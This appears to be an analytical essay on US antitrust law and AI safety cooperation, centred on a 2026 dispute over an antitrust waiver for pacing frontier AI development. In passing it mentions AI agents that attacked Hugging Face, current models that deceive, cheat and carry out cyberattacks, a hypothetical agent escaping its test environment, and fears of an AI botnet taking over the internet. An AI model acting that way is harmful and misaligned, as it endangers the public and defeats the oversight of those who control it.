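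A long renewal has support in both parties. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension unless it comes with a ban on government pressure over online speech. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December 2026 the Senate's majority leader began preparing a vote on a package that would combine government funding with possibly the defence bill, but that the parties were still negotiating the text.

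Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how companies share information, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This matters for AI because many AI developers are newer to such sharing than banks or security companies, and their lawyers have less experience to draw on when reassuring them.

### Agreements that the government sponsors

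The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws.

Competitors can't set up such an agreement by themselves. The government first has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. A federal official chairs the meetings at which the companies work out the terms. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general has to find in writing that its purpose couldn't reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. In court, a company that uses the agreement as a legal defence has to prove that it stayed within the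 agreement, and it loses that defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical goods during the pandemic. The Act's definition of "national defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so Section 708 could plausibly cover an agreement on AI-driven cyberattacks against power stations. It might also cover a temporary joint slowdown, which neither the research Act nor the cybersecurity Act protects. However, a slowdown would be a very different use from coordinating medical supplies, and it would require an administration that wanted it and an attorney general willing to certify that no milder measure would work.

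### Petitioning the government together

The protection for joint lobbying comes from the courts. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the trucking companies, and had presented some of their material as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers' business. It declined to read the Act in a way that would stop people from telling their government what laws they wanted. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), the Court applied the same rule, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, to lobbying executive officials.

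AI developers that jointly ask Congress to order a pause keep this protection even if the bill would burden smaller rivals. If the bill becomes law, they aren't liable for the harm it does to competition. The protection doesn't cover a "sham", in which companies use the government process itself to hurt a competitor and don't care about the result, for example by filing baseless objections to delay the competitor's permits.

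The doctrine applies to requests for government action. If developers compared launch dates while drafting their bill, a court could treat the exchange as a separate violation. The doctrine also would not protect a pause they started themselves, as the Washington lawyers' case showed. Within those limits, petitioning is the safest way for competitors to pursue a pause, and it could produce a law that binds every developer.

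### The missing collaboration guidelines

For most joint projects, companies used to look first at the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in April 2000. The guidelines described how officials would weigh a project's harms and benefits. According to Pillsbury, they also set out "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable.

One zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. Another covered research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with the joint one. Neither zone applied to price fixing or other conduct that is illegal per se. Two frontier developers working together on safety research might have qualified for the research zone if three comparable competitors continued to work separately. It would have been much harder for all six members of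 the Frontier Model Forum to qualify together.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* reports that they did so because the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

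This did not change the Sherman Act or any court decision, so joint research that was lawful in November 2024 remained lawful in January 2025. But companies lost a document they could show to a cautious board, or to a judge as evidence of how the agencies understood the law. They had already lost the healthcare guidance on exchanging price and wage information. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) had relied on that guidance in many industries for nearly three decades, and found it clearer on information exchange than the 2000 guidelines.

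On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a joint inquiry with the FTC into possible new guidance on collaboration among competitors. The FTC (2026) accepted comments until 24 April. The agencies had published no draft when the law firm Wiley wrote *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, and in July the Chamber said the update was still in progress.

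No replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was considering guidance on AI safety and mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement in that connection. On 17 November, antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for such guidance. The 2014 statement would be a good model for guidance on sharing jailbreaks and incident reports, but it offers little help with release dates or limits on training, where developers most need an answer.

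### Business review letters

A company that can't wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department's antitrust division for a business review letter. In the letter, the division says whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that the company has described but not yet begun. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose.

The division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme go dormant, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). In a 2013 letter, it said it had "no present intention" to challenge a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. Demand rose when companies needed to cooperate quickly. The division received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019, but issued nine letters in 2020, at the start of the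 pandemic.

On 8 July 2026, Dina Kallay, a senior official in the division, announced that the programme had reopened. A company has to hand over all relevant data and anything else the division asks for. The division may then say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it might sue, or decline to answer. Replies used to take three to six months in most cases, but the division now has fewer staff, and Morrison Foerster expects that replies could take longer. This timescale would suit a permanent arrangement for sharing information about incidents better than a joint test of a model due for release in eight weeks. During the pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information, and they could offer AI developers the same.

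A favourable letter is useful because the division is the only federal body that can bring criminal antitrust charges. According to its regulations, it has never prosecuted a company that made a full and true disclosure and received such a letter. The letter does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September could have done so even if all four companies had held one.

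The division can also withdraw a letter after issuing it. On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the relaunch, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, use the relaunch and the withdrawal together to show the value and limits of such letters. The company had held its letter for 39 years, longer than any AI developer could reasonably plan for, but the withdrawal came just after the division had invited new requests, which gives applicants good reason to ask how long their own letters would last. A new head of the division might also take a different view of AI cooperation. Skadden reported in late November that Woodward was still in charge on an interim basis while the president's nominee, Adam Candeub,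 waited for a Senate vote.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has asked for a letter. The division normally publishes a request only when it answers, so one could be pending. Woodward said publicly that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and in November the Chamber's experts were still recommending letters as something that might help. A developer might hesitate to apply because it would have to describe its plans in detail to the government, and a plaintiff could later read much of that description.

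## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for broader protection than a business review letter offers. The request divided the largest developers and drew objections from antitrust enforcers of both parties.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved in a way he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics*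 (2026) objected that he never explained how he arrived at that forecast.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use extra time well. He thought even one or two more years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

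Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own; coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step raises the antitrust problem, because the companies would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would require government support. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote in which he specified "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to The Indian Express, he also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

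A waiver for conversations would let rivals discuss dangers without fear of a lawsuit, but it would not necessarily protect a promise to train fewer or smaller models. Much of the later argument was confused because some people were talking about protecting conversations and others about protecting such a promise.

Amodei thought that developers could not deal with the risk separately, because commercial pressure pushes them into a race to the bottom and several companies had already had similar, though less severe, incidents. Coordination would give them more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But he preferred regulation of all American frontier companies to a voluntary agreement, calling it the "most effective method of pacing" because it would also cover those that refused to cooperate, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Laws take time, so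 he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The waiver was therefore meant as a temporary measure until Congress acted.

### Enforcers and rivals respond

On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption can then free existing companies from competing with each other. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. Mondaq reports that at the same event he compared the combination of regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging".

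Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department was more welcoming, but he also thought existing law could accommodate safety work. On 17 September he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* ("US considers updating antitrust rules in view of new AI risks").

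Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that developers don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

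Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, likewise said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to discuss safety. He disclosed that they had been doing so for several weeks, and compared their work to cooperation on safety among airlines. The talks seemed to concern safety measures rather than a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. They also produced the plan for an industry standards body. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

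Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to who would set the standards. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not write the rules for such an important technology behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere does not oppose common standards as such, since in November it signed the international declaration that promised them.

In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a broader accusation, that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's campaign for regulation, months before Amodei asked for a waiver, but his suspicion was similar to Ferguson's.

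In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published anonymous answers from antitrust experts it had asked about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expected Congress to write an incoherent, one-size-fits-all statute. Another warned that politics might shape a statute and that technology would soon make it outdated, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw their guidance. At least one would have accepted an exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

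### The argument for a waiver

Amodei's case for a waiver depends on four premises:

1. Developers will not slow down enough unless they coordinate.
2. Antitrust law forbids that coordination, or frightens companies away from it.
3. The government can write a waiver that covers safety work and little else.
4. The safety gained is worth more than the competition lost.

#### Do developers need to coordinate?

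Some developers have already slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its next model's security and alignment. The shortest delay that he had said could greatly reduce the risk was a year. A developer that waited that long while its rivals continued would probably lose far more customers than one that waited six weeks.

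Good practices can also spread without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his recruiting, but OpenAI did quickly match his promise of embedded evaluators. The same influence may not persuade companies to accept a long delay, because evaluators cost little compared with a year's lost sales.

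Kanter is right that a company can make its own product safer without asking its rivals, but it may not choose to if that would mean losing its lead. Khan relies on existing law, but damages deter a company less if a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. One of the Chamber's contributors thought developers had already shown that they don't respond to such incentives, but concluded that governments should regulate AI in advance rather than exempt the companies from antitrust law.

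Coordination among American companies would also leave out Chinese ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap in ability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. Amodei wants to prevent that by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the model, however, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not increase that fear.

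Developers therefore plausibly need to coordinate on long delays, because delaying alone is expensive. They have much less need to coordinate on testing their own models, fixing their own filters or admitting evaluators.

#### Does antitrust law stop them?

In June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead explained that an agreement to slow development would be very risky under current law. Lehane and Kanter were not disputing this when they said that safety talks need no exemption, because holding such talks is different from agreeing to slow development.

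Legal uncertainty may have kept companies from doing other safety work that is lawful. Felstead (2025) wrote in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust scrutiny "may deter" joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources. One of the Chamber's contributors also accepted that, without an exemption, companies might avoid beneficial cooperation. Anthropic, as quoted by aicentral, has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

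None of these statements identifies a project that a company abandoned because of antitrust law, and no such case appears to be public. What the companies have actually done suggests that legal fear has not stopped much:

- In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share safety information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic's stated reason for not planning many more such tests was the effort involved.
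- By April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would not comment on that work specifically, but said that collaboration in AI was "something that we monitor", Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports.
- In September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been holding safety talks for weeks, and none had asked Woodward for a meeting.

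This evidence is incomplete because a project that a lawyer stops at the first meeting leaves no public record, and legal advice is usually confidential. The companies that went ahead may also have left out the most useful topics. They could settle the question fairly easily by giving Congress a confidential list of the projects they dropped and the legal advice behind each decision.

Until they do, their public statements deserve some caution. A waiver would give Anthropic legal protection and perhaps a commercial advantage. OpenAI had a reason to deny needing one, since admitting the need would have suggested that its talks were already unlawful. Lehane's statement is good evidence that the companies were talking, but it does little to show that a court would approve of everything they discussed.

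By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). This need not contradict Woodward, who spoke three weeks earlier and about his own office, but it suggests that some in the industry wanted more than a waiver limited to conversations.

#### Can a waiver stay narrow?

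Suppose engineers from three AI developers meet to discuss an agent that escaped from its test environment. They explain how it escaped and which repair worked, and then one suggests that nobody train a similar agent until all three companies have installed the repair. A waiver for "safety conversations" would clearly cover the explanation. If it also covered an agreement to delay training, the companies could call almost any delay a safety measure, but excluding such agreements would deny protection to the kind of coordination that Amodei thinks matters most.

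Congress could try to solve this by permitting only certain limits, but a limit on the pace of AI progress is hard to define. Amodei's model for a limit on recursive self-improvement is the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, but The New Indian Express points out that those agreements restricted missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. Enforcing such limits could also expose each company's training plans to its rivals.

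A waiver could still list the permitted subjects, exclude release dates and prices, require a government official to attend meetings and keep a record, and expire after a year or two. Those terms would suit the exchange of threat reports well. If the companies used the waiver to agree on a slowdown, the terms would control how they reached the agreement but not how much competition it removed.

The word "waiver" also makes the protection sound quicker to obtain than it is. Only Congress can stop private plaintiffs from suing, and they filed their lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay appeared. If new laws take too long to deal with the danger, a law creating the exemption may also come too late. Amodei could reply that Congress might attach a short exemption to a must-pass bill, as two senators had already tried to do.

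#### Would the benefits exceed the risk of a cartel?

Il Foglio compares the proposal to the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists". Preachers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and illegal sellers supported them because they were good for business. A company that voluntarily accepts a costly rule gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on rivals that can less easily afford it. A $1 million audit, for example, equals 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 5 per cent for one with revenue of $20 million.

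Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A joint slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage when it was most valuable. Amodei's phrase about not sacrificing commercial advantage can be read the same way, though he may only have meant that no developer should lose customers for being careful.

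A company's financial interest doesn't make its warning false, so the two sides still have to be weighed. Let *q* be the probability that a waiver leads to useful cooperation that would not otherwise happen, and *B* the value of that cooperation. Let *c* be the probability that the companies use the waiver to form a cartel, and *C* the harm that the cartel would do. The waiver is worth having if

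*q* × *B* > *c* × *C*

If *B* is 100, *C* is 40 and *c* is 10 per cent (all invented figures), *q* has to be above 4 per cent. For threat reports, *q* is probably low because companies already share them, but a tightly drafted waiver would also keep *c* low. For a slowdown, *q* is much higher because the law is a real obstacle, but *c* is also much higher because an outsider would struggle to tell a sincere slowdown from a cartel.

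Someone who expects an imminent catastrophe will set *B* so high that almost any chance of preventing it justifies the waiver. Ferguson and Amodei disagree at least as much about that danger as about antitrust law. *B* should count only the benefit a waiver would add beyond what the alternatives could achieve. A law that could slow every developer without allowing private agreements between them would provide most of the benefit with less risk of a cartel.

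### The alternatives to a general waiver

| Proposal | What it would cover | Would it stop private lawsuits? | Could it permit a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks-Schiff exemption | Information about listed threats | Yes, for that information | No |
| Wider statutory safe harbour | Joint safety research and testing | Yes, or it could limit damages | Only if Congress included it |
| New agency guidance | Whatever the agencies describe | No | Unlikely |
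| Talks run by government | Matters that officials put on the agenda | Only if a statute protects them | Possibly |
| Legal duty on every developer | Conduct that the law requires | Yes, for the required conduct | Yes, if the law orders one |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the narrowest exemption. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The exemption would therefore cover jailbreaks related to biological threats and AI agents that escape control, which the existing cybersecurity exemption may leave out. The provision on Chinese companies would also protect the developers' income, so it needs tighter limits than the other two.

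Lawfare published a broader plan, based partly on the cybersecurity law, for statutory safe harbours covering good-faith safety cooperation. A safe harbour for joint research and testing would help developers whose projects go beyond exchanging warnings. If Congress doesn't act, the agencies could announce that they will judge such research under the rule of reason.

Guidance could come sooner, and the agencies could correct it more easily. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has asked them to adopt a 25 per cent market-share threshold for joint research, according to aicentral. Such a threshold might protect two small developers but would do little for the leading ones, whose combined share would probably exceed it. Guidance on sharing jailbreaks and incident reports would help more because it would not depend on company size.

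Government could also act as an intermediary between the companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Each developer can deal with such a body separately, and officials can pass on a warning without the commercial details. Officials could also host talks on a slowdown, but their encouragement alone would not make an agreement lawful. Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay, seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

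A legal duty would make an agreement between developers unnecessary, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Hot Air says investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a full year of fines would equal about 0.02 per cent of that valuation. A developer that expected to gain billions by being first could choose to pay the fines, so the law would also need a power to stop a release.

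Amodei's second essay, published in November, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. It also described the middle step of his September plan differently. Originally, frontier companies were to coordinate with one another, with government support where the law required it, but now democratic governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI".

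A legal duty does not remove Ferguson's worry, because large companies can lobby for rules that only they can afford. But legislators would have to debate the rule in public, smaller companies could argue against it, and the largest developers would not be permitted to settle anything else among themselves. These are good reasons to prefer a legal duty to a waiver for limiting the pace of development. A narrow exemption for sharing threat information also seems reasonable, since a legal duty to report to the government doesn't necessarily protect a company that warns its rivals.

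### The defence bill and the position in December

Press reports disagreed about what had happened to the Banks-Schiff exemption. In mid-September, Bloomberg's source said that the senators' proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. But on 17 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Her account and its headline suggest that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer certain.

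The two accounts may describe different versions of the bill. The House passed its own version, but a Senate procedural vote failed 50–46 on 14 July, so the Senate did not begin debating one, according to MeriTalk. A provision could therefore be in a Senate draft without either chamber having approved it. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that in late November lawmakers were still proposing changes and hoped to pass a final bill by the end of the year. In early December the parties were still negotiating. The exemption had not become law, and there appears to be no public confirmation that it was in the text under discussion.

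A general waiver was even further off. No agency had published the guidance on safety cooperation that Woodward had mentioned. In its compliance memo of 3 December, the Justice Department stressed that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

On 19 November, Trahan had published a revised outline of her bill with Obernolte, now called the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January and were still debating which committee should write its AI legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no more legal protection for their talks than when Lehane disclosed them, and all three were among the four defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit.
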